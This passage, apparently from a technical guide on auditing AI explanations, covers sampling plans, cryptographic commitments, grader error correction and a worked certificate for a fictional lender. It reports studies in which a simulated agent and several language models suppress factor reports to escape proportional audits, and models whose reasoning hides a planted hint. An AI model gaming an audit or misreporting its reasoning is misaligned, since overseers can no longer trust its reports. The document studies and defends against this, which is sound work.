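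But an auditor who can't afford to check everything may concentrate on the factors that the model reported as important. Under proportional auditing, with a budget of *k* checks, factor *j* gets checked with probability *k* × *p*ⱼ/Σ*p*. The report now also determines how often the model pays for noise. If a factor's true influence is 0.5, an honest model loses 0.083 on average each time the auditor checks it. A model that reports zero for everything is never checked and loses nothing. (The paper assumes that an all-zero report triggers no checks. An auditor could refuse to accept such reports, but the model could still gain by reporting only the factors with the least noise.)

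Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks replaces one distortion with another, because the model then increases its reward by giving moderate scores to factors that had no influence.

The paper's remedy is to reserve a share α of the budget for checks that ignore the report and to spread them evenly over all the factors. A factor reported as zero may then still be checked, and the model pays for the misreport. The paper proves that telling the truth beats reporting all zeros whenever α is above a threshold. If every factor has the same influence Δ, its formula simplifies to

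threshold = (1 − Δ) / (1 − Δ + *n*Δ).

| True influence of every factor | 3 replacements | 10 replacements | 30 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 47% | 23% |

The paper calls the threshold small and suggests a floor of 10%. This floor worked on the paper's data, but the table shows it can be far too low for weak influences, which may be what an auditor is looking for. More replacements per factor lower the threshold. If the auditor ignores the report entirely, there is no threshold, and the truth is the unique best report. With a smaller floor, the theorem rules out only complete suppression, so the paper relies on simulations for partial distortions.

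The simulated agent calculated its best report for 4,000 records from real models. Under proportional auditing, it reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and suppressed the other 36.9% to zero. The truthfully reported factors were presumably those with no influence, for which zero is the truth, because the agent inflated the same share of factors when the simulation added the bonus. The agent therefore seems to have suppressed nearly every factor that mattered. Some of these cases may have been ties, because a factor whose replacement always changes the answer has no noise, and reporting it truthfully carries no penalty either. A 10% floor brought truthful reporting to about 98%, and the result was the same under two other scoring formulas.

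The team also had each of five Qwen and DeepSeek models choose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always chose suppression under proportional auditing and the truth under report-independent auditing, which mostly shows that they can pick the largest number. When the models had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their payoffs, they moved in the predicted direction, most clearly the two strongest models.

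The paper treats these results as evidence of the direction of change, not of how models would behave once fully adapted. All the models ran through commercial interfaces with randomness turned off, and other models may behave differently. Changing one factor at a time also misses influences that appear only when two factors change together.

Current models may not exploit a bad audit rule unprompted, but there is little reason to rely on that, because a floor doesn't increase the number of checks. The same reasoning applies to whole letters. If a bank labels some letters as sensitive and the auditor checks mainly those, the bank gains by labelling fewer.

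### Fixing everything before the draw

The other ways of steering depend on what the provider knows and when. An audit can block most of them by taking these steps in order:

1. Fix the explanation procedure, the random seeds and the stated criterion.
2. Have the provider commit to all its explanations.
3. Draw the sample with public randomness, and keep it secret until then.
4. Match the audited explanations to the ones users received.
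5. Retire the instances after use.

Hinns and colleagues recommend that a policy constrain the choice of random seeds, for example by requiring the provider to declare them in advance. But a provider such as a bank can still try 50 seeds in private and then declare the one it likes best. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a joint draw. The provider commits to a secret number, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the random choices, so neither side can steer the result. Hinns and colleagues also want the provider to state its computing budget as a number of evaluations, because a faster machine can run more evaluations within the same time limit.

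The criterion and the method are harder to protect, since nobody can choose them at random. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standards for each sector, which would leave a bank with fewer options to try.

In the second step, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from all 20,000 letters. The string doesn't reveal the letters, but it no longer matches them if the bank changes any. A common design, the Merkle tree, combines the letters' digital fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. The bank can later reveal a single letter and prove that it was in the original set by supplying 15 other fingerprints, usually less than half a kilobyte in total.

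Nobody draws the sample until then, so nobody can leak it early. The random numbers can come from a lottery or another public source that both sides named beforehand and neither controls. Anyone can repeat the selection to check it, which also protects the bank from an auditor who picks the worst letters.

Some audits must keep the sample hidden for longer because the provider has to produce new answers. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider answers every question in a large pool and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset using private information retrieval, an encryption technique that lets the provider return an answer without learning which one. In their tests, a retrieval from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds.

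The provider can still alter answers throughout the pool. To catch this, the auditor includes some questions whose real answers it already has, for instance from the provider's public service. Godinot and colleagues consider a provider that wants to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups on COMPAS. They estimate that with 50 known answers, the auditor would catch the provider 68% of the time if the sample were open and 90% if it were hidden.

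The second figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the provider erases the whole gap by altering 156 of the pool's 2,778 answers. The provider in the paper wants only an 80% chance of passing the fairness test. By a normal approximation, about 95 altered answers would give it that chance, and the auditor would catch them about 75% of the time. Known answers also rarely reveal very small changes. On a dataset of social media posts where seven altered answers out of 18,225 were enough, 50 known answers gave less than a 3% chance of detection with either kind of sample.

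### Matching the audit to what users received

A committed set of letters is of little use if the bank sent applicants different ones, so the auditor can contact a random sample of applicants and compare their letters with the committed versions. If 5% of the letters differ, comparing 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If only a fifth of applicants reply, the auditor has to contact about 295, and the calculation then assumes that people with altered letters are as likely to reply as anyone else.

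The auditor should check whether applicants found independently appear on the bank's list, which can reveal omissions, and trace the people on the list, which can reveal invented applicants. Adding 20,000 invented letters that all pass would halve the failure rate without improving any real letter.

Applicants can do part of this work themselves if each letter comes with its Merkle proof, since anyone can check the proof against the published string. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a similar protocol for a model's decisions, which uses digital signatures and a commitment for each exchange. Users can publish the commitments on a web server for the auditor to check later. The protocol adds very little computation to each decision.

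An applicant who has only their own explanation letter has nothing to compare it with. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) liken a remote service that lies about its reasons to a nightclub bouncer who makes up a reason for turning someone away. They prove that a single explanation can't expose the lie, and show that comparing several is unlikely to expose it in practical settings.

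### Why used instances should not return

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 20,000 letters are faulty. The auditor checks 200 letters and finds ten faulty, and the bank corrects only those ten. If the auditor rechecks the same 200 letters, they all pass, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate. But 990 letters are still faulty, so the true rate is 4.95%.

The formula fails because the letters now depend on the sample. This can also happen by accident, when a developer keeps whichever changes improve the score on a test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 features each and labelled the cases at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. They split the cases into a training half and a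 test half, selected 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both halves, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test half because they had used that half to choose the features.

They also offer a partial remedy, an algorithm that controls what the developer learns from the test set. If the training and test results are close, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the test result with random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the false result. The test set still can't be reused indefinitely, because the algorithm's guarantee holds for only a limited number of disagreements.

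Where instances are plentiful, it's simpler to draw new ones. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total needed for *T* rounds with a fresh set each time:

*T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²).

Twelve monthly audits need 1,235 new instances each, or about 14,800 in total, to measure every failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence in all 12 together. If all 12 versions of the explanation system had existed before the first audit, one set of 1,235 instances would have been enough for all of them.

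Even with fresh samples, a provider can retake the audit until it passes by chance. A provider with a true failure rate of 5% passes the 59-instance plan only 4.8% of the time, but it has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The auditor can limit the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter. For 20 attempts, testing 117 instances in each would keep that provider's chance of passing at least once below 5%.

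### Proving that an explanation came from the stated procedure

Even a committed letter may not come from the model and procedure the bank declared. An auditor with full access can rerun the procedure, but banks usually want to keep their models private. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank show it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used.

Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the real model's outputs at random points around the case. The bank first commits to its model's weights, the numbers inside the model. With each explanation, it then proves that it used those weights, the agreed settings and the jointly drawn random points. To save work, the proof shows only that the bank's linear model is close enough to the best one, without repeating the search for it.

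For small neural networks and 300 random points, generating a proof took 1.17 minutes on a server with 64 processors and checking it took 0.11 seconds. A variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for all 20,000 letters would take one such server 16 days, but a sample of 59 would take a little over an hour.

Language models are vastly larger than these networks, which had only two layers of 16 units. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. A system that proves whole generated texts processes 86 to 174 tokens (word fragments) a minute, but with models of at most 270 million parameters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and the cost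 is far beyond commercial viability for the largest models.

The computing time needed may be falling quickly, though. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one graphics processor. Special hardware that certifies which program it ran is another fast option, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

A valid proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. LIME may describe the model inaccurately, and a language model's account of its own answer can be false even if the auditor knows which model wrote it. Yadav and colleagues point out that a provider could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require another proof about how the provider trained the model.

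A proof also doesn't prevent the bank from omitting what else it tried. If the bank trains 50 models and commits to the one whose explanations mention gender least, all of its proofs will be valid, and none will reveal the other 49. The joint draw prevents the bank from picking a favorable seed, but the bank can still pick a favorable model or favorable settings, such as how wide an area LIME covers.

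## Allowing for graders' mistakes

Even if a bank can prove which model wrote an explanation and how, someone still has to judge whether the explanation is good. A computer can check whether a counterfactual explanation flips the decision, but free text needs a grader, who may be a person or another language model. Both make mistakes, and most of the sample sizes so far assume that the grader makes none.

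Two numbers describe how often a grader is right. Sensitivity is the probability that the grader flags an explanation that really fails, and specificity is the probability that the grader passes one that is really fine. "Really" here means according to the audit's written rule, applied with unlimited care. (Studies of model graders often swap the two terms, because they count a correct answer as the positive result.)

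With a true failure rate *p*, the share of explanations that the grader flags is

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 2% of a bank's 20,000 letters fail, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The grader flags 360 of the 400 bad letters, but also 980 of the 19,600 good ones. The observed failure rate is 6.7% instead of the true 2%, and about 73% of the flags are false alarms.

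A plan that allows no failures is impractical with a grader that wrongly flags 5% of good explanations. To certify a failure rate below 2%, an auditor needs 149 instances that all pass. Even if a provider's explanations were all perfect, this grader would pass all 149 in only about one of every 2,000 audits (0.95¹⁴⁹).

The auditor could allow some flags. Graders would flag 5% of a perfect provider's explanations and 6.7% of those from a provider at the 2% limit, so the auditor has to tell these two rates apart. Keeping the risk of error at 5% in each direction takes about 2,050 instances, with up to 118 flags allowed.

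Public health officials have the same difficulty when they try to show that a disease has been eliminated. Handali and Pawitan (2012), in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, consider a tapeworm test with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, officials who test 500 people can allow at most 15 positive results. But 500 uninfected people would produce 20 false positives on average, so a region with no infections would pass only 15% of the time. Officials would need to test about 5,000 people to raise that to 80%. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a similar cut-off for small populations such as herds.

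These plans depend heavily on knowing the grader's specificity. If it were 96% instead of 95%, a provider with a 2% failure rate would pass the 2,050-instance plan about 55% of the time instead of 5%.

### Correcting the observed rate

An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for *p*. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

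corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%. The divisor, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the grader separates failures from passes. When it is zero, the grader flags good and bad explanations equally often, so the correction is impossible.

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. If *f* is the observed rate among *n* graded instances, and the auditor estimated the sensitivity from *a* known failures and the specificity from *b* known good explanations, the variance is about

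[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*² × sens(1 − sens)/*a* + (1 − *p*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*b* ] / *J*².

With 1,000 graded letters, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points if the grader were perfect. With the imperfect grader, it is 0.93 points even if the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly, so matching the perfect grader's precision would take 4.4 times as many letters. If the auditor has to estimate those error rates from 100 bad and 100 good letters, the standard error is 2.7 points, which is larger than the failure rate.

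Nearly all of that increase comes from the specificity, because 98% of the letters are good. The auditor would need about 730 letters known to be good just to make this error as small as the sampling error.

The correction can leave an estimate very uncertain, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which was measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

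Testing very good graders also takes a lot of labelled cases. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, measuring a specificity of 99.5% to within half a percentage point takes 1,226 known negatives.

The usual confidence interval for the corrected rate, which relies on the normal approximation, performs poorly (*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap that redraws the data, the grader's sensitivity, and the grader's specificity, so the interval reflects uncertainty about all three.

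If experts have to label cases anyway, the auditor could use their labels alone, without the model grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than this, assuming that the model can grade an unlimited number of cases. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it does so only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 90%, the range is 17% to 83%. None of the seven model graders they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to help, although one was on an easier benchmark. A provider seeking a certificate will usually have a failure rate below these ranges, so the expert labels alone would be more precise.

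An advantage of the correction over prediction-powered inference, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that the labelled cases don't need to have the same failure rate as the audited population. An auditor can therefore collect bad explanations from elsewhere instead of reading about 5,000 random letters to find 100 failures. But this works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both sets.

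It is risky to assume that a grader's error rates carry over from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident estimate that the better model is worse, as happened in this test. An auditor therefore shouldn't borrow a grader's error rates from an audit of another provider.

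### How accurate model graders are

Many papers report only how often a model grader agrees with people, but when failures are rare, a grader can agree often and still miss most of them. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people and two model graders judged the faithfulness of 130 readouts from a tool for studying a model's goals. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 93.8% of them, the same rate that a grader would get by approving everything. It withheld approval from only one of the eight readouts that people had not approved, so its sensitivity to failures was 12.5%.

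Cohen's kappa shows the problem more clearly. It was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, catching six of the eight failures. But with so few failures, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 35% to 97%.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, got around the shortage by planting failures. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the earlier ones. Three model graders then looked for the fault, either in that one step with the steps before it or in the whole solution. The graders also read the original versions, which gives their specificity. The last column applies these figures to a population in which 2% of explanations fail:

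| Grader | What it judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One step | 82.7% | 88.6% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One step | 94.7% | 70.4% | 94% |
| o4-mini | One step | 92.0% | 89.6% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole solution | 89.3% | 45.1% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Whole solution | 88.4% | 50.7% | 96% |
| o4-mini | Whole solution | 94.2% | 59.6% | 95% |

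The sensitivities for whole solutions overstate how well graders find errors. The best grader, o4-mini, flagged 94.2% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 68.0%, so some of its flags were presumably false alarms on solutions that happened to be altered. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining graders could raise single-step detection above 98%. But if a flag from any of the three graders counted, the false-alarm rate would be at least 29.6%, the rate for DeepSeek alone.

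The graders were also poor at noticing omissions, which matter most in an audit for selective explanations. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, they still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. A reference grader that could see the deleted steps gave 2.2.

These graders are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better. The test also covers only mathematics and checks only whether each step follows from the last. A chain of reasoning can pass that test and still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

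### Disagreement about what counts as faithful

Grading more letters makes the observed failure rate more stable, but in the bank example it settles at 6.7%. Correcting for graders' mistakes then brings it to 2%, provided that everyone agrees which letters really fail. If two careful graders apply different standards, grading more letters only gives a more precise failure rate under each standard.

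Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how large the difference can be. The data come from the planted-hint study of 12 openly available models described earlier, which used 498 multiple-choice questions. Young took the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and compared three classifiers for deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

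- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

(The pattern list's rates for the five types of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%, so the paper must contain an error in one set of figures. The other two classifiers' rates are consistent.)

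Sampling error is small. The 95% intervals are 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet, so a larger sample would not close the gap. The gap was widest for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to please, where the pipeline found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. For hints about how the answer would be graded, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%.

In a typical disagreement, the model mentions in its reasoning that a professor suggested answer B, then writes that careful analysis also leads to B. The pipeline classifies this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis as the real reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems closer to what a reader of an audit needs, since the model had changed its answer when it saw the hint. But an auditor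 who only wants to know whether the model disclosed the hint would prefer the pipeline's.

The choice also changes which model looks best and how many cases an auditor needs. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The earlier figure of 29 cases for catching a failure by the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, uses Sonnet's verdicts. Under the pipeline's verdicts, that model fails in only 2.4% of cases, and the auditor needs 124.

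The direction of the disagreements can help an auditor distinguish careless grading from a difference in standards. If two graders are equally careless and share a standard, each should pass about as many cases that the other fails. On the hints that appeal to the wish to please, the pipeline passed 883 cases that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet passed only two that the pipeline failed. Young had no human labels to show which classifier is closer to people's judgement.

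People can disagree too. In *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests reasoning about pictures, the agreement score for faithfulness was 0.443 between two people and 0.488 between a person and the model grader. One reason was that the model had a list of the relevant spatial relations, while people saw only the picture. The sample also deliberately included many borderline cases.

By contrast, in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the majority of five annotators agreed with the model grader about whether an output was faithful to its task on all 100 items. The annotators had the source document, the claim and a rubric with eight defined behaviours. A clear rule and the right documents may therefore remove much of the disagreement, although with only 100 items the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3%.

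### Errors in the reference labels

An auditor needs cases with trustworthy labels to measure a grader's sensitivity. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few such collections for language models' reasoning. Two experts labelled each reasoning trace independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. A grader may look better on such a collection than in an audit, because an auditor can't discard the difficult letters.

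In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed the 1,304 labelled traces in the public release. They tested several automatic signals, such as how much the answer's probability changes when a step is removed. On traces with correct answers, the better signals had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67. On traces with wrong answers, none did detectably better than chance, though modest effects are still possible. A model grader, GPT-4o-mini, did better on both, but its AUROC fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

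The step-removal score did worse than chance, with an overall AUROC of 0.349. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer without one of its steps, so its reasoning looks unimportant. An answer may depend more on a made-up justification.

An auditor can't assume that a grader's sensitivity is the same for every kind of case. If a grader misses more failures when the model's answer is wrong, its overall sensitivity falls as the share of wrong answers rises. The auditor can estimate the grader's error rates separately for right and wrong answers and correct each group's failure rate before combining the two rates.

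In their reanalysis, Angdembay and colleagues also found a mistake in the benchmark's documentation. Each trace has a code from 1 to 4 that records whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is faithful. The documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Angdembay and colleagues compared the codes with the stored answers and found that 407 of the 409 readable answers with codes 1 and 2 were wrong, and 785 of the 788 with codes 3 and 4 were right. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

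The faithfulness labels were unaffected, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have concluded that detection fails on correct answers instead of wrong ones. The labels had also changed between versions. In the release, 69% of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the original paper. An auditor should record which version of a labelled set they used and check a few codes against the raw cases.

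### A grading procedure

If experts can read some of the explanations, the auditor can avoid most of these difficulties:

1. Write down the rule for a failure, with examples of borderline cases, before grading starts.
2. Have two people independently grade the same random subsample. If their disagreements mostly run in one direction, clarify the rule and start again with new cases.
3. Have a third person settle the remaining disagreements.
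4. Grade the full sample, and have experts confirm or dismiss every flag.
5. Have experts regrade a random selection of the passes.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about documents, offers an example to follow for the second and third steps. Four trained annotators worked in pairs, and a fifth settled disputes after talking to both annotators. Kappa was 0.82, even though model graders had disagreed on these cases.

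For the last two steps, the auditor should mix flagged and passed letters without showing the first verdict, so that the experts don't defer to it. In a sample of 1,000 of the bank's letters, the grader would flag about 67, of which 18 would be real failures. The 933 passes would contain two more failures. If the experts regrade 200 of those passes and find one failure, the stratified estimate of the failure rate is (18 + 933/200)/1,000 = 2.3%.

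The experts need to regrade passes as well as flags. If they read only the flagged letters, they would see 18 real failures and 49 good letters. Because the grader had flagged all of them, it would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this distortion, known as verification bias, in medical tests.

However, regrading a few passes may not be enough. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that the usual corrections work badly when the data contain few missed cases. In the bank example, the experts would find no failures in the 200 regraded passes about 60% of the time. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 12 missed failures among the 933, which would raise the failure rate in the sample from 1.8% to 3.0%.

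Even so, confirming and regrading is much more precise than correcting the observed rate:

| Design, with a true failure rate of 2% | Expert readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model grades 1,000 letters, corrected with error rates from 100 bad and 100 good letters | 200 | 2.7 points |
| Experts grade 267 random letters | 267 | 0.86 points |
| Model grades 1,000 letters, experts check 67 flags and 200 passes | 267 | 0.52 points |
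| Experts grade 1,000 random letters | 1,000 | 0.44 points |

Confirmation also makes the plan that allows no failures workable, because only confirmed failures count against the provider. If the experts dismiss every false alarm, a perfect provider always passes. The auditor still has to allow for failures that the grader misses. With a sensitivity of 90%, the grader correctly flags only 1.8% of letters when the failure rate is 2%, so the plan needs 165 instances instead of 149. At a sensitivity of 60%, it needs 249. In a sample of 165, the grader would flag about eight of a perfect provider's letters, and having experts read those eight lets the auditor avoid the 2,050-instance plan.

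## Writing a certificate that the sample supports

After grading, the auditor has a sample size and a number of failures, and has to turn them into a claim that people who never saw the sample will rely on. Readers who don't know which letters the claim covers will probably assume that it covers all of them. A certificate should therefore contain:

- the population, meaning whose explanations it covers and between which dates
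- the definition of a failure, with any threshold, the stated criterion and its tie-breaking rule
- the auditor's level of access
- the sampling design, including when the provider committed to its explanations and how many audits it had already attempted
- how many instances the auditor checked and how many failed, group by group
- the upper bound and its confidence level
- how often the graders make mistakes, and how the bound allows for this
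- any cases left out of the population, and why
- an expiry date, and the changes that would end the certificate sooner

An explanation auditor should sample the letters that applicants received, not explanations that the software could produce for random inputs. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026), by Thind, Liang and colleagues, shows how much the choice of population can matter. The paper studies software that searches for the cheapest acceptable design, for example for a water network, using a learned model to predict whether a design meets a requirement such as minimum pressure. Engineers can allow for the model's errors with a safety margin calibrated on random inputs, but a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the software returned. The search favours cheap designs, and some of those look acceptable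 only because the model is wrong about them. The team therefore calibrates the margin on a sample of returned decisions.

### One audit from start to finish

Tarn Credit is a fictional lender. Between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 it refused 20,400 people and sent 20,000 of them a counterfactual explanation. The other 400 were suspected of fraud and got no explanation. The auditor has full access to the stated procedure. An explanation fails if the change it describes would not lead to approval, if the stated procedure produces a higher-ranked candidate, or if the wording leaves out part of the change.

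Tarn's own tests suggest that about 1% of its letters fail. If so, Tarn cannot expect a certificate for a limit of 1%, because the audit is designed to refuse one to a lender at the limit. Tarn and the auditor agree on a limit of 3%, or 600 people. This number depends on how much harm a bad letter does and on what the parties will pay for, and no formula produces it.

The certificate will have 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% chance of error. The auditor allows 4% for an unlucky sample and 1% for overestimating the graders' sensitivity. To test the graders, the auditor will mix in 100 letters with planted faults in the wording. If the graders catch all 100, their sensitivity is at least 95.5% (0.01^(1/100)), with 99% confidence. This assumes the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones.

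With that sensitivity, the smallest workable plan is 111 letters with no failures. But a lender with a true failure rate of 1% would fail that test about two times in three. The auditor instead chooses 500 letters and allows up to seven failures, a test the same lender would pass about 87% of the time.

Tarn commits to all 20,000 letters, and lottery numbers then determine the draw. The auditor stratifies by source of income, in proportion to the size of each group. A computer reruns the procedure for every sampled letter, and two people compare the wording with the computed explanation. They catch all 100 planted faults and find four real failures:

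| Group | Refused applicants | Letters checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 13,000 | 325 | 1 |
| Pensions and benefits | 5,000 | 125 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 50 | 3 |

The estimated failure rate is 4/500, or 0.8%. The exact upper bound at 96% confidence is 1.89%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.955 gives 1.98%. The auditor rounds this up to 2.0%, since rounding a bound down would weaken the guarantee. The ordinary exact bound is still valid for this stratified sample because each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. If anything, it is slightly too high.

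The failures are concentrated among the self-employed. If every letter were equally likely to fail, at least three of the four failures would fall in this group only about 0.4% of the time. The auditor finds that the letter template has no sentence about years in business, so an applicant who needed a higher income and two more years of trading was told only about the income. With full access, the auditor searches the letters of all 2,000 self-employed applicants and finds this fault in 118. That count is exact, but it covers only this one kind of failure.

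The certificate could then read:

> Tarn Credit sent explanations to 20,000 refused applicants between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. After Tarn had committed to all 20,000 letters, we checked 500 drawn at random in proportion from three income groups. This was Tarn's first audit. Four letters failed the attached definition, which includes the ranking criterion and tie rule. With 95% confidence, at most 2.0% of the 20,000 letters fail. This limit allows for graders missing up to 4.5% of failures. Three of the four failures were among the 50 self-employed applicants in the sample, and a later search found a single fault affecting 118 letters to that group. We do not claim that the limit holds for the self-employed. We reran the stated procedure but could not see what else Tarn had tried. We excluded 400 people suspected of fraud, who received no explanation. This certificate is not valid evidence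 about current letters after 30 June 2027, or after any change to the model, explanation software, criterion or letter template.

The expiry date limits how long anyone may use the result as a guide to newer letters. It doesn't apply to the claim about the 20,000 letters, which will be as true in ten years as it is now.

Tarn's marketing department might prefer a different sentence based on the same data: "Independent auditors found that 99.2% of our explanations are accurate, so you can trust the reason we give you." The 99.2% is the share of the sample that passed, not a limit on the failure rate among all letters. "Accurate" is much broader than the specific check the auditors made, and "are" applies a result about last year's letters to this year's. "You" includes self-employed readers, for whom the estimated failure rate is 6% and the 95% upper bound is 14.8%, even before allowing for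 failures the graders missed.

The sentence also leaves out the people who got no explanation. If the 400 excluded applicants counted as failures, the bound for all 20,400 refusals would be 3.9%, which is above the agreed limit. Tarn may have had good reasons not to explain its fraud checks, but readers need to know about the exclusion to judge that.

### Several claims at once

Tarn might also want a separate certificate for each income group. Every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the claims, so with three groups and joint confidence of 95%, each claim gets an error of 1.67%. These are the resulting bounds, before any allowance for the graders:

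| Group | Failures | Bound at 95% for this group alone | Bound at joint 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1 of 325 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Pensions and benefits | 0 of 125 | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Self-employed | 3 of 50 | 14.8% | 17.5% |

The middle group meets the 3% limit by itself but not as one of three joint claims. Ten more letters without a failure would have been enough to meet it jointly, if the auditor had planned for them. An auditor who notices afterwards that this group had no failures, and certifies only that group at the ordinary 95%, is using the same sample to choose the group and to test it.

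The cost rises faster with more groups and a lower limit. Suppose an auditor wants to certify that the failure rate is below 1% in each of ten groups, with joint confidence of 95%. Each group then gets an error of 0.5%, and the number of failure-free instances it needs is

*n* ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2,

so 528 in each group and 5,280 in all. Without the correction, 299 in each would seem to be enough. But if all ten groups had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them got a certificate.

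If the ten groups are small, the correction for small populations reduces the number of instances needed. With 2,000 people in each group, 464 instances per group are enough, or 4,640 in all. If the samples are independent, a slightly sharper formula than Bonferroni's reduces the number per group only from 528 to 525, so it is hardly worth using.

Overlapping groups reduce the number of letters needed much more. Five two-way splits, such as men and women or people under and over 40, also make ten groups, but every letter then belongs to five of them. If the splits are fairly even, little more than 1,056 letters could cover all ten groups. The Bonferroni correction still applies because it doesn't require the claims to be independent.

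The auditor can also put the groups in a fixed order before the draw, test each at the full 95% confidence level, and stop at the first group that doesn't qualify. This keeps the joint error at 5% with only 299 instances per group. But if the first group fails, the other nine can't be certified, however good they are.

### When more instances cannot settle the question

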